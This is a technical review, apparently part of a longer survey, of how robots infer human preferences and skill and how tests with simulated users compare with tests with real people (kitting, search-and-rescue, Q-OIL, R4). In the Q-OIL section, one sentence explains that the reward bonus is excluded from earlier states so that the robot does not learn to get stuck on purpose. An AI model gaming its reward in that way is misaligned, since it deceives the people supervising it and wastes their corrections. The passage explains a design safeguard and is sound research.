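The errors were also several times larger with people than in simulation. People made three pizzas instead of ten and pressed the buttons only when they chose to, whereas the simulated users responded to every action. A fairer comparison would stop the simulation after three pizzas and have the simulated users skip as many button presses as people did.

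Each participant picked a preference from a list, and the experimenter went through hypothetical situations with them to make sure they had understood it. This gave the researchers correct weights to score against, but a participant with no opinion on cheese and sauce still had to choose something. The preferences were therefore only partly the participants' own, and were close to assigned objectives.

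The researchers computed the estimates only after the session, so they could not have the robot act on them and ask participants whether its behaviour had improved. They could still have estimated the weights from the first two pizzas and used them to predict the person's next actions and button presses on the third. That would have checked the estimates against what participants did, without relying on the preference they had picked from the list.

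### People who don't want the robot to copy them

A robot can learn what someone wants from it by watching their actions only if those actions reflect what they want the robot to do. That assumption seems reasonable for making pizza, since someone who puts the cheese on first will probably want the robot to bring it first. It is less reasonable for driving, as Palan and colleagues note by citing a 2017 experiment by Basu and colleagues, *Do you want your autonomous car to drive like you?*, which found that people did not want their autonomous cars to drive as aggressively as they themselves did.

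Suppose someone drives one second behind the car in front but, as a passenger, would want a gap of two seconds. Collecting more driving data would not reveal this difference. The robot sees hundreds of gaps of about one second. Because the driver is so consistent, it infers a low temperature and confidently concludes that this person likes short gaps. If the researchers then tested the robot's predictions on further driving by the same person, the predictions would be extremely accurate.

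Adjusting the temperature does not solve this problem, because this driver's gaps are too short every time. To discover the difference between how the person drives and how they want the car to drive, the researchers have to ask about the car's driving, for instance by letting the person ride with both gaps and choose one.

In a standard simulated user, the same reward function produces both the demonstrations and the judgements of the robot, so the way the user drives always matches the driving it prefers. Researchers could simulate a difference between the two by giving the user one set of weights for driving and another for judging, and then measure how many comparisons the robot needs to recover from misleading demonstrations.

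DemPref might recover fairly quickly, because it uses demonstrations only as a starting point. In the later version that combined it with information gain, the researchers assumed a temperature of 50 for demonstrations and 1 for comparisons. A reward difference of 50 in a demonstration then counts for no more than a difference of 1 in a comparison. They meant this to allow for clumsy demonstrations, but it also limits the harm from demonstrations that are skilful but unwanted.

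### Labellers who disagree with the programmed reward

People can also want something that the researchers' reward function leaves out. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) report a small example in *Residual Reward Models*. Their method starts with a rough reward, such as one an engineer wrote by hand, and learns a correction to it from comparisons. They tested it mainly with simulated teachers that answered according to the task's programmed reward.

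The researchers also had five volunteers compare short clips of a simulated robot arm opening a window. The volunteers could make up to 400 comparisons, in batches of 20, while the robot trained. With this little feedback, the robot learned to open the window faster and more reliably with their method than with PEBBLE, the standard method they built on.

The paper illustrates one kind of comparison in which most labellers preferred the clip with the lower programmed return (the total reward over the clip). The researchers explain that a movement can score well and still look clumsy or indirect. The programmed reward for this task depends only on how far the window has opened and how close the gripper is to the handle, so clumsiness doesn't lower the reward unless it affects one of those. The paper doesn't give the number of such comparisons or the share of labellers who answered this way,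 so it shows that the disagreement occurs but not how common it is.

A simulated teacher that always follows the programmed reward would never choose the lower-scoring clip. One that makes random mistakes sometimes would, but only by accident. Cao and colleagues tested their method on simulated teachers who gave the wrong answer 10% of the time on a button-pressing task. A standard method's success rate fell to 16%, while theirs, with a hand-written starting reward, stayed at 99%. In that test, an answer that contradicts the programmed return is wrong by definition, so the robot should ignore it. But a person may give the same answer because the higher-scoring movement looks clumsy, and a robot that ignores that answer ignores what the person wants.

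The volunteers also saw each clip's return displayed above it. The researchers wanted to avoid ties and offered the number as a guide for pairs that were hard to judge. This makes the disagreement harder to interpret. The volunteers may have deferred to the number, in which case they would have disagreed with the programmed reward more often without it. Some of their answers on close pairs repeat the programmed reward and don't show their own preferences. The feedback given to the robot is therefore more like a simulated teacher's than it would be in a home, where nobody has a score to consult.

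Showing the scores could also have led labellers to choose the lower-scoring clip. A labeller who noticed that the higher-scoring clip looked awkward might have thought that the researchers wanted people to overrule the score. To test this, researchers could hide the scores on a random half of the comparisons and see whether people choose the lower-scoring clip more or less often there. Repeating some of those comparisons later would distinguish stable disagreements with the score from slips.

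The human test measured how often the robot opened the window, so a clumsy success counted as much as a graceful one. The success rate would not show whether the labellers' objections to clumsy movement changed what the robot learned. Having people choose between the final movements of the two trained robots, without knowing which robot made which, would have shown this.

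## Comparing skill estimates with operators' known experience

Because experimenters can assign participants preferences but not skill levels, they usually test a skill estimate by recruiting people who already differ in training, past use of the robot or expert ratings, and checking whether the estimate distinguishes them. If β measures skill as intended, experienced operators will mostly get lower values than beginners.

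One way to measure how well β separates experienced operators from beginners is to pair every experienced operator with every beginner and count the pairs in which the experienced one has the lower β. An estimate unrelated to experience would rank about half the pairs correctly. Even a perfect estimate of skill would rank some incorrectly, because some beginners learn within minutes and some people stay clumsy after years of practice.

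The label has to come from outside the task that the robot watched. Suppose packing a kit of parts takes at least 30 actions, and one worker uses 32 while another uses 40. A robot that counts every unnecessary action as an error gives the second worker the higher β. The second worker also comes out worse if the researcher checks β against the number of actions or the time taken, because all three measures depend on the same unnecessary actions. The measures would still agree if the second worker was normally the better of the two and a phone call had distracted him or her.

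A third worker, with ten years' experience, uses 38 actions because she packs the fragile parts last and has to fetch some containers twice. A robot that assumes her only goal is to use few actions counts the extra eight as errors and rates her skill too low, and her action count seems to confirm that rating. Her experience would conflict with both measures and give the researcher a reason to ask why she packs that way.

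Preferences can also make someone look more skilled than they are. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2024 method by Liang and colleagues that identifies the best robot teachers by how few interactions they need. Users judge what the robot has learned, so someone with low standards finishes quickly and is counted as a good teacher.

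### The 2019 kitting study

In 2019, Carreno-Medrano and colleagues estimated the skill of people packing kits on a screen. Participants had to bring a container to an unloading area, take out a part, place it on a tray and put the container back. The instructions were to use as few actions as possible, so the robot treated the objective as known and estimated only β.

A planning program calculated how many actions the participant would need to finish the kit after each available action. It sorted the actions into optimal ones, redundant ones and mistakes, which add the most actions. The robot considered 46 values of β, corresponding to temperatures from 0.2 to 2. At a temperature of 0.2, a participant takes an optimal action 93% to 99% of the time, and at 2, only 33% to 50%. The robot updated its belief after each action and took the most probable β as its estimate.

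The researchers recruited 35 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and analysed the 28 who completed all seven kits. The seven who dropped out may have included some of the least skilled, which would narrow the range of skill tested.

As with the six warehouse drivers, the researchers did not compare the estimates with any record of past experience. They ranked participants on each kit by total number of actions and by β, and the rank correlations between the two ranged from 0.93 to 1. High correlations are almost inevitable because both rankings come from the same actions. The correlation was lowest on the sixth kit, partly because the two measures weigh errors differently. For example, two participants each made four non-optimal choices, but one made two mistakes and the other made one.

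The study's "expert" and "novice" labels have the same problem. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues called participants experts on a kit if they took at least 0.6 standard deviations fewer actions than the mean, and called everyone else a novice. By this definition, the robot needed about 20 actions to identify the novices on a hard kit and between 10 and 30 on an easy one.

The estimate became informative early, which is the more useful finding because a robot has to decide how much to help before the task is over. On almost all the kits, the estimate after about 25 actions had a correlation of at least 0.7 with the final number of actions. But the final number includes those 25 actions, so part of this correlation is built in too. The researchers could instead have used the β from one kit to predict how many unnecessary actions the same person would take on the next.

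They also acknowledge that a skill estimate can be poor because the participant's understanding of the task differs from the robot's model of it, or because that model is wrong.

### Supervising a search-and-rescue robot

Jiang and colleagues had information about operators' experience from outside the task. Their 27 participants were staff and PhD students at Monash University and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Participants watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels and could intervene once in each by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to. The robot's movements until then came from a recording, so everyone saw the same difficulties. The simulation stopped when the participant placed the waypoint, and the researchers later continued it to see how much more of the tunnel the robot would have explored.

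After the study, the researchers sorted participants by self-reported experience with AI, robotics and similar simulations into 11 novices, 11 intermediates and 5 experienced operators. The experienced operators had been using the simulator for one to five years. Participants had also taken a quiz meant to assess expertise, but the groups are based on the self-reports.

| Measure | Result | p |
|---|---|---|
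| Time of intervention | Novices earlier than intermediates and experienced operators | 0.002 and 0.003 |
| Position of the waypoint | Novices different from experienced operators | 0.003 |
| Area explored afterwards | Novices less than the other two groups | < 0.001 |
| Area explored afterwards | No clear difference between novices' interventions and no intervention | 0.13 |
| Confidence in the intervention | No clear difference between novices and experienced operators | 0.97 |

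Novices intervened at obvious signs, such as the robot standing still, while more experienced participants gave it time to free itself. Experienced operators were also better at pointing the robot away from where it had failed. Most participants wanted the robot to ask when it needed help, and expertise had no significant effect on that preference.

Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average, experienced operators at 6.8 and intermediates at only 4.2. These figures come from just 19 participants, but they suggest that a robot can't tell who is skilled by asking people how sure they are.

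As in Ghosal and colleagues' study, the p-values for timing and waypoints are probably too small, because the analysis treated all 108 interventions as independent. Only five operators were experienced, so one unusual person among them could also strongly affect the results.

The timing results don't fit the usual idea of skill as low randomness. The choice model predicts that the least skilled participants will be the most erratic, but the novices' timing varied less than the other groups'. They seem to have consistently followed a rule that worked badly. A robot that knew the best time to intervene would estimate a high β for them, even though their behaviour was easy to predict. If it was also inferring preferences, it might conclude that they disliked seeing it stuck. That may have been true of some of them, and a skilled but cautious supervisor would also intervene early.

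In one of the four tunnels, the robot explored more on its own than after people intervened. To score an intervention, a researcher therefore needs to know what the robot would have done without it. Jiang and colleagues could find this out because they used a simulation.

### How little an experience label can mean

*Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a program that corrects an operator's movements during assembly tasks. The 16 participants were all male students aged 20 to 30. Participants counted as novices if they had previously recorded fewer than 20 trajectories by remote control, and as experienced if they had recorded at least 50.

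The trials took over 20 hours in total, or more than 75 minutes per participant on average. If each trial lasted three minutes, a typical novice would have recorded over 20 trajectories by the end of the study and would no longer meet the definition of a novice.

The 12 novices meshed gears or inserted pegs, while the 4 experienced operators threaded a nut onto a bolt. The paper reports that the program helped novices succeed more often and experienced operators work faster, but this difference could come from the tasks rather than the people. Validating a skill estimate on these recordings would run into the same problem, because a difference in β between the groups might only reflect the difficulty of their tasks.

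### Learning from demonstrators of mixed skill

Researchers often use robomimic, a collection of recordings released with *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), to test methods that pool demonstrations from people of mixed skill. For its multi-operator data, six people each gave 50 demonstrations per task, steering a robot arm by remote control. Two operators are labelled "better", two "okay" and two "worse". *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning robot controllers, still used these recordings in October 2026.

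All 300 demonstrations for each task are successful. An operator who often failed would be represented only by their successes, so the recordings may understate differences in skill.

The source of the grades also matters. *Freeze, Don't Clone* calls the three levels "experienced", "adequate" and "inexperienced", which suggests that they are based on the operators' past experience, while *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* says only that the groups reflect proficiency. If the grades were assigned by looking at the demonstrations, checking a skill estimate against those grades would be partly circular, like checking β against the number of actions in the kitting study.

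Alongside its shared policy, the 2022 method estimates an expertise value ρ for each demonstrator. When there is a fixed list of possible actions, it assumes that

P(action) = ρ × P(action under the shared policy) + (1 − ρ)/(number of actions).

A demonstrator with ρ = 1 follows the shared policy exactly, and one with ρ = 0 acts at random. Unlike β, ρ does not depend on how harmful an error would be, so a random action is as likely to be disastrous as harmless. ρ can also vary from state to state, but the researchers used a single value per demonstrator for human recordings because letting it vary had not improved the results.

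They tested the method on a task where the arm places a square nut on a rod. The table compares the method's success rate with that of the best ordinary imitation method, which ignores who gave each demonstration.

| Operators in the training data | Ordinary imitation | With estimated expertise | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 39.3% | 46.7% | 7.4 |
| Okay | 45.3% | 53.3% | 8.0 |
| Better | 66.0% | 72.7% | 6.7 |
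| Worse and okay | 55.3% | 59.3% | 4.0 |
| Worse and better | 73.3% | 77.3% | 4.0 |
| Okay and better | 74.0% | 77.3% | 3.3 |
| All six | 78.0% | 78.0% | 0 |

The grades clearly reflect differences in the recordings, since robots trained on the better operators' demonstrations succeeded more often. But estimating expertise should help most when the operators differ most, and here it helped most when both operators had the same grade and didn't help at all with all six operators. The gain may depend more on having little data, because each grade contributed 100 demonstrations and the same-grade datasets were therefore the smallest. Part of the gain may also come from other differences between the two programs, as the researchers copied the ordinary method's scores from the robomimic paper. The success rates are therefore weak evidence that the method correctly estimated who was skilled.

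The paper's chess experiment compares the skill estimates with players' ratings, an outside measure that reflects their results against other people. The researchers divided the players in a set of about 10 million online games into five groups by rating, then estimated ρ for each group from endgames with only kings and pawns.

The skill estimates rose with chess rating, from 0.9207 for the lowest-rated group to 0.9329 for the highest. Under the model, this means about 7.9% of the weakest group's moves were random, compared with 6.7% of the strongest group's. Five groups would be in the right order by chance only once in 120 times. However, the estimates for the top two groups differed by just 0.0001, and each estimate used far more decisions than a robot will observe from one operator. All chess players also want to win, so the test doesn't show whether the method can distinguish low skill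 from an unusual objective.

The paper explains how the method can make that mistake. Suppose two routes are equally good, and skilled operators go left 75% of the time. The method could correctly learn a shared policy that goes left 75% of the time, with ρ = 1 for everyone. But it could also infer that going left is always correct and that everyone has ρ = 0.5, because 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% is also 75%. The researchers prove that data from other states can rule out such alternatives under certain conditions, including that the method is given in advance the skills each state requires.

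### Errors that follow a personal pattern

Both β and ρ treat a person's errors as random. In *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021) instead look for a pattern in each person's errors. In their setting, the robot acts and the person provides a label, which is the action the robot should have taken. People often do this badly, especially in real time.

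The MIND MELD method learns an embedding for each person, a short list of numbers that describes how the person's labels tend to be wrong. It uses the embedding to predict the correct labels. Its developers tested it in simulation and with human participants, and report that it improved people's labels by 63%.

For example, a teacher might always turn the steering wheel 10 degrees too far, give or take 2 degrees. A robot that models these errors as random will treat the teacher as a poor driver because the errors are large, and will give their advice little weight. If the robot subtracts 10 degrees from every label, the remaining error is only about 2 degrees. The robot can learn this correction only from examples with a known right answer, so it needs something like the calibration tasks that Ghosal and colleagues used to measure β.

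### Skill that changes during a session

The methods so far assume that a person's skill stays the same while the robot watches. Suppose an operator repeatedly chooses between two moves that differ in value by 1, and picks the better move 60% of the time in the first half of a session and 95% in the second. The matching temperatures (β) are about 2.5 and 0.34. A robot that fits one β to the whole session gets about 0.81. At the end of the session, it still predicts errors on more than one move in five, although the operator now makes them on only one in twenty.

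Letting β fall over time would solve this if beginners' errors were random. But many come from not knowing how the robot or the environment works, and those tend to go in a particular direction.

Giles and Chan (2020) simulated demonstrators who learn by trial and error in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*. The demonstrators start with no idea which actions are valuable and use the rewards from each trip to revise their estimates. They choose actions by applying the usual choice model to their current estimates. Their temperature, β, never changes, so a robot that attributed their progress to a falling β would be wrong.

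In one experiment, a demonstrator moved around a five-by-five grid with a hole and two rewarded squares. The robot had to infer which of 25 reward functions was correct, and initially gave each a probability of 4%. When it assumed that the demonstrator had already learned the task, the probability it gave the correct function was barely above 4% even after 181 trips. The earliest trips misled it most. Assuming that a practised demonstrator was still learning harmed the robot's inference similarly.

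The robot usually did better when it treated the demonstrator as a learner, even if it assumed the wrong learning rule. Giles and Chan varied how much the demonstrator relied on the total reward from a trip rather than on its own estimates of what would follow. For a demonstrator in the middle of this range, the robot gave the correct reward function a probability of at least 20% under most of the assumed learning rules.

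Learners can reveal preferences that experienced people do not. In Giles and Chan's simplest example, someone takes one of two actions and receives an apple or a banana. If the fruit is random regardless of the action, the choices of someone who knows this reveal nothing about which fruit they prefer. But a learner who receives a banana and then switches to the other action probably wanted an apple. The robot can infer this only if it sees which fruit the person received and knows roughly how people learn from outcomes.

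In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) mathematically study two kinds of learner: those whose average excess loss over the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero, and those who gradually approach the best policy that the choice model allows. They prove that some inference methods have guarantees in these settings and that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

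Real people may not learn by any of these rules, so *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) estimated the learning rule from recordings. Twelve people steered a robot arm by pointing a finger in front of a webcam, while the software biased the arm in one direction. A newcomer who doesn't expect this bias will aim straight at the target and miss on the same side each time. Every command is sensible for the arm they think they are steering, but a robot that judges the commands by how the arm really moves will infer a high β.

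Tian and colleagues represent the person's beliefs about the arm as a set of numbers, and a neural network predicts how these numbers change after each movement the person sees. They trained the network so that the beliefs it predicted made the recorded commands as probable as possible under the choice model. In simulation, where they knew the learners' true beliefs, the predictions became more accurate as the fit to the commands improved.

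The researchers could not check real people's beliefs in this way, so they measured how far each command was from the best one for the arm's true behaviour. Ten other participants used the arm in two conditions. In one, they learned alone. In the other, the arm altered their commands to teach them about the bias, at first by exaggerating it. Their commands were significantly better with the teaching arm (p = 0.001), although each condition had only three demonstrations of about a minute. This is consistent with many of the errors coming from a mistaken belief, but it doesn't show that the network tracked each person's beliefs correctly.

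Researchers can also compare estimates for the same person before and after practice. Two groups of operators may differ in preferences as well as experience, but one person's preferences probably change little in an hour. If β falls with practice while the estimated preference weights stay the same, the robot is probably separating skill from preference. If the weights change instead, the robot may have mistaken the person's early clumsiness for a preference.

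The researchers could run part of this test on the kitting study's recordings, because after the training kit participants completed an easy, a medium and a hard kit, and then another of each. The objective was fixed, so they could check only whether β fell. If people chose their own objective, a change in the weights would be harder to interpret because, as Tian and colleagues point out, people sometimes discover that they like something only after trying it.

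## Running the same algorithm with simulated and real people

In most of the studies so far, the simulated and human tests differed in more than who gave the feedback. For example, Candon and colleagues' simulated users made ten pizzas each, while their participants made three. A paired test runs the same algorithm on the same task with both kinds of user, so it measures the gap more directly. Such tests are fairly rare. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* cites a review of preference-learning algorithms published between 2012 and 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of them on people outside their own team.

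Paired tests can answer three separate questions: whether the simulated user acts as people do from moment to moment, whether the algorithm scores as well with people as in simulation, and whether both tests rank competing algorithms in the same order. A simulated user can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose three algorithms learn a task with human help and reach these success rates:

| Algorithm | With people | With simulated user 1 | With simulated user 2 |
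|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| B | 70% | 85% | 76% |
| C | 40% | 60% | 42% |

Simulated user 1 overstates every success rate by 15 to 20 points but ranks the algorithms correctly. Simulated user 2 is never off by more than 6 points but wrongly ranks B above A. User 1 is therefore better for choosing an algorithm, and user 2 is better for predicting how often a robot will succeed.

Researchers usually measure rank agreement with the Spearman correlation. For n algorithms without ties,

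rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1)).

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Simulated user 2's order swaps two neighbours among three algorithms, which gives 0.5. With six algorithms, swapping two neighbours gives 0.94.

### Two earlier pairs

In policy shaping, a teacher watches a program learn a task and labels its actions right or wrong. Griffith and colleagues introduced the method in 2013. It assumes that each label is correct with a fixed probability C, which measures the teacher's skill at judging. Suppose the learner is undecided about an action and then receives d more "right" labels than "wrong" ones. By Bayes' rule,

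P(action is right) = C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d).

With d = 3, the learner is 98% sure if C is 0.8 but only 77% sure if C is 0.6. Neither C nor ρ, the expertise value used with pooled demonstrations, measures how harmful a mistake would be.

According to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), policy shaping outperformed other methods with simulated feedback in 2013, and Cederborg and colleagues validated it with human trainers in 2015.

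A later paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021), tested what happens when the learner has the wrong C. It used a small version of Pac-Man and eight simulated trainers whose C ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. Estimating each trainer's C worked better than assuming 0.8 for all of them or learning without feedback. In tests with one trainer at a time, using the wrong C severely reduced performance. If the learner knows that a trainer is always wrong, it can learn as much from that trainer as from one who is always right.

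All these simulated trainers judge an action by the same standard throughout training. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) found that whether real people praise or criticise an action depends on how the learner currently behaves. For example, a teacher might praise a clumsy grasp from a robot that has never held anything, then criticise the same grasp a week later. No single value of C can represent this, because the label changes with the robot's progress and the teacher is not making a mistake either time.

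The other early pair used *Overcooked*, the cooking game on which Laidlaw and Dragan later tested their model. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll and colleagues (2019) trained some agents with copies of themselves and others with a model that imitated recorded human play. The agents trained with the human model did much better when paired with a simulated human. They also did better with real people, but by a smaller margin than the simulation had predicted.

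### When people take over from a learning robot

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) makes a more detailed comparison for robots that learn from interventions. A person watches the robot practise a task and can take over, steer for a while, and hand back control. A simulated supervisor therefore needs a rule for when to take over and a policy for how to steer afterwards. Under one common rule, the supervisor considers only the robot's current action and takes over if that action is much worse than the best one available.

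The researchers recruited eight participants familiar with steering robots by remote control. Each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks, which gave 24 training runs, about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 time steps. Participants watched two camera views and steered with a SpaceMouse, a knob that the user pushes in the direction the arm should move. The robot used the same learning algorithm in every run.

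The researchers also trained a separate robot to do each task well and used its value function V* to judge the recorded actions. The robot gets a reward of 1 for finishing the task and nothing before that, and each step of delay reduces the reward's value by 1%. A state d steps from the goal therefore has a value of about 0.99^d, which is 0.78 at 25 steps and 0.61 at 50.

By this measure, the robot's current action was about as good when people took over as when they did not. But people took over when the value had levelled off or fallen in the steps just before, and this held for every participant and task. A rule that responds to single bad actions therefore does not capture what prompts people to intervene.

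The instructions may explain part of this. According to the paper, participants intervened when they judged the robot to be unsuccessful or making insufficient progress. If the experimenters used those words in the instructions, participants who watched for stalled progress were partly following them.

### How good the corrections were

The researchers scored each action by comparing how long the robot would need to reach the goal after it with how long it would need after the best action:

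score = steps to the goal after this action / steps to the goal after the best action.

The researchers calculated the number of steps from the value function, since a value of 0.99^n corresponds to n steps. A perfect action scores 1. Human corrections averaged 3.16, while human demonstrations of the tasks averaged 1.91.

These averages are hard to take literally. A step in the wrong direction usually adds two steps, one out and one back, so with 25 steps to go the score would be 27/25, or 1.08. A score above 3 requires something unusual, such as a dropped object, a goal only a step or two away, or an error in the estimated values. The gap between corrections and demonstrations is better evidence than either average, but it compares different situations. Demonstrations start from a normal position, whereas corrections often start when the robot is already in trouble.

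Other measures also suggest that the corrections were imperfect. In 30% of takeovers, the robot was further from the goal at the end than at the beginning. Depending on the participant, 52% to 70% of corrections were better than the action the robot had chosen.

Some of the steering that looked poor may have been part of a different plan. After training, the robot preferred different actions from the ones people had chosen in the same situations, although both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time. Teegavarapu and colleagues suggest that the person and the robot had settled on different ways of doing the task, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. Someone who wants to grasp from the other side must first move the arm away, and V* may count that as a setback if V* comes from a robot that always grasps from the near side. As with the warehouse drivers, it is hard to tell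 poor skill from a different intention.

### A model based on progress

From these data the researchers built a new rule for when a simulated supervisor takes over:

P(takeover at time t) = p₁ if V*(state at t) − V*(state at t − k) < δ, and p₀ otherwise.

The rule compares the current value with the value k steps earlier. If the change is below the threshold δ, the supervisor takes over with the higher probability p₁. The researchers set the two probabilities from how often people had intervened. They then tried every k from 1 to 32 with thresholds from −0.5 to 0.5, and kept the pair that best predicted the human interventions. The result was k = 9 and δ = −0.158 for all participants and tasks.

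Precision is the share of predicted interventions that people really made, and recall is the share of people's interventions that the model predicted.

| Model of when people intervene | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| At random, as often as people do | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| When the current action is poor | 0.114 | 0.449 |
| When recent progress is poor | 0.175 | 0.606 |

People would intervene at about 84 of every 1,000 time steps. Over the same 1,000 steps, the progress-based model would predict about 290 interventions, and about 51 of those predictions would be correct. The model based on the current action would predict about 330, with about 38 correct. The progress-based model is clearly better, but more than four in five of its predictions are false alarms.

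The comparison may also slightly favour the model. The researchers tuned and scored it on held-out human data, but the paper does not state that they used separate sets for the two steps. Reusing the same data would raise the scores, though probably not by much, because a rule this simple cannot memorise 200,000 steps. The paper also describes no similar tuning for the rival model, which might have done better with a well-chosen threshold.

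The fitted threshold doesn't quite match the paper's account of why people intervene. The model counts progress as poor only if the robot's value falls by more than 0.158. That would happen if a robot 25 steps from the goal were suddenly about 48 steps away, as it might be after dropping the object. If the robot stands still for nine steps, its value doesn't change, so the model does not count this as poor progress. The model therefore detects setbacks better than hesitation, which may be one reason it misses 39% of people's interventions.

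### Six algorithms in the same order

To test whether the progress-based supervisor was good enough for comparing algorithms, the researchers trained robots with six of them. The algorithms differ in how they use a takeover:

| Algorithm | What it does with a takeover |
|---|---|
| HIL | Adds the person's steering to the experience from which the robot learns by trial and error |
| HG-DAgger | Imitates the person's steering |
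| RLIF | Penalises the robot for what it did just before the takeover |
| BC+RL | Combines imitation with learning by trial and error |
| Q-OIL | Adds a small reward bonus for the steps under human control to BC+RL |
| Q-OIL without imitation | Uses the bonus but does not imitate |

Q-OIL, the paper's method, uses the bonus to make the robot explore where people steer it, but excludes the bonus when calculating the value of earlier states. Otherwise the robot would also value the states that led to the takeover, and could learn to get stuck on purpose.

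Four people each supervised all six algorithms on two simulated tasks, which gave 48 runs. Q-OIL had the highest success rate and needed fewer interventions than the other algorithms. HG-DAgger learned something but relied too heavily on people's imperfect corrections, while HIL and RLIF failed to learn in the time available.

The researchers then repeated the training with three simulated supervisors, which were identical except that each used a different one of the three rules in the precision table to decide when to take over. Once in control, each steered with a partly trained robot policy that succeeded about 50% to 70% of the time. The lengths of their takeovers came from the human recordings, excluding the longest quarter.

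The algorithms ranked in the same order with the progress-based supervisor as with people, a rank correlation of 1. The rankings with the other two supervisors matched less closely. Random takeovers made HIL look better than it was with people, and takeovers triggered by poor actions favoured HG-DAgger. A researcher who relied on the common rule could have concluded that robots should imitate corrections more closely than is wise with real people.

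A perfect match is unlikely to be luck. Two random orders of six algorithms have a 1 in 720 chance of matching exactly, so the chance of at least one match among three supervisors is about 1 in 240.

The human ranking is the weaker part of the comparison because it rests on eight runs per algorithm. If success rates had a standard deviation of 15 points across runs and two algorithms truly differed by 5 points, their eight-run averages would come out in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. HIL and RLIF, which both failed to learn, may have been that close. Four other people might therefore have produced a slightly different ranking, which the progress-based supervisor would not have matched perfectly. It is fairer to say that the supervisor got the main differences right on two tasks.

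The match might not extend to beginners either. All eight people whose interventions shaped the rule were already used to steering robots. In Jiang and colleagues' study of a search-and-rescue robot, novices intervened earlier than more experienced operators, and their interventions helped less. The supervisor's skill also affects how the algorithms rank. When Teegavarapu and colleagues varied the quality of the simulated corrections, most algorithms learned quickly from a perfect supervisor, and imitation algorithms were competitive. Q-OIL had its largest lead with the weakest supervisors, so the researchers would have seen much less reason to prefer it if they had tested only on a simulated expert.

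### Why a poor predictor can rank well

A model with a precision of 0.175 can reproduce a ranking perfectly, partly because precision and recall depend on exact timing. If the model takes over three steps before a person would have, that counts as a false alarm at one moment and a miss at another. For the robot, the two takeovers are nearly the same, because the supervisor rescues it from the same difficulty.

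Another reason is that all six algorithms train with the same simulated supervisor. If it intervenes too often, every robot gets too much help. This distorts the success rates but does not change how the algorithms rank, as long as the extra help benefits each one about equally.

Some errors in a simulated user help one algorithm more than another. A simulated supervisor that reacts to each poor action corrects the robot before it gets into serious trouble, which probably favours an algorithm that copies corrections over one that learns from its own failures. Precision counts this kind of error the same as a takeover that comes a moment early, so researchers cannot use it to judge whether tests with a simulated user will rank algorithms correctly. Similarly, Milli and Dragan found that predicting people's behaviour better need not lead to better inferences about what they want.

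### Ratings that differ without spoiling the learning

Real people can also behave quite differently from simulated ones without making learning much worse. The participants in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* often gave different ratings to motions with similar programmed rewards, but the paper's method, R4, learned nearly as well from their ratings as from simulated ones.

Participants rated 100 short clips per task. Seven rated an arm reaching for a target and six rated a hopping robot, with some doing both. They chose how many rating levels to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. Some levels had only one clip. The simulated ratings were much tidier, because the researchers divided the range of returns into bands and gave every clip in a band the same rating.

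R4 copes with this variety because it uses only the order of the ratings. It picks one clip from each level, ranks the clips by the return that its current reward model predicts, and compares those ranks with the ratings:

error = average of (predicted rank − rating level)².

If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the error is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. The method then adjusts the reward model to reduce this error. The method doesn't depend on how much better a 7 is than a 6, so it doesn't matter that people use the scale differently.

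The disagreements were also fairly harmless. Misordering two clips with returns of 50 and 52 does little harm, because a robot that prefers the slightly worse motion loses only 2. Misordering clips with returns of 10 and 90 would be much more damaging. Random mistakes between similar clips also tend to cancel out over 100 ratings.

For each participant, the researchers trained five reward models and used each one to train a separate robot. They report only a small gap between R4's performance with human ratings and with simulated ones. R4 also beat an older rating-based method with both kinds of ratings (p < 0.006 with human ratings). The methods therefore rank in the same order in both tests, but with only two methods, this would happen half the time by chance.

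The researchers measured performance by the programmed reward, so the small gap shows only that people's ratings were good enough to teach the programmed task. As in Cao and colleagues' window-opening test, the result doesn't show whether the robots moved as each participant wanted.

### Why the two results can both hold

In R4's human study, participants rated clips from a fixed collection. An unusual rating changed one of 100 labels and had no effect on which clips the person saw next. In the Q-OIL study, every takeover changed what happened afterwards. If a supervisor steps in early, the robot does not reach the failure that would have followed, so it learns something different and makes different mistakes later. Small differences between simulated and real supervisors can therefore accumulate over thousands of steps.

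The R4 paper also includes experiments in which ratings arrive during training and influence what the robot does next, but these used only simulated ratings. Human ratings might cause more problems in this setting. MacGlashan and colleagues' findings suggest that a participant might give a high rating early in training to a robot that only stays upright, then become stricter as it improves. R4 allows the rating levels to change during training, but a change in what a given level means could still impair its learning.

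The studies also tested simulated users in different ways, and a simulated user could pass either test and fail the other. In R4, one method had to reach about the same score with simulated ratings as with human ratings. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' study, results with simulated supervisors had to rank six algorithms in the right order, although those algorithms react differently to the same mistake.

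### Language models as simulated users

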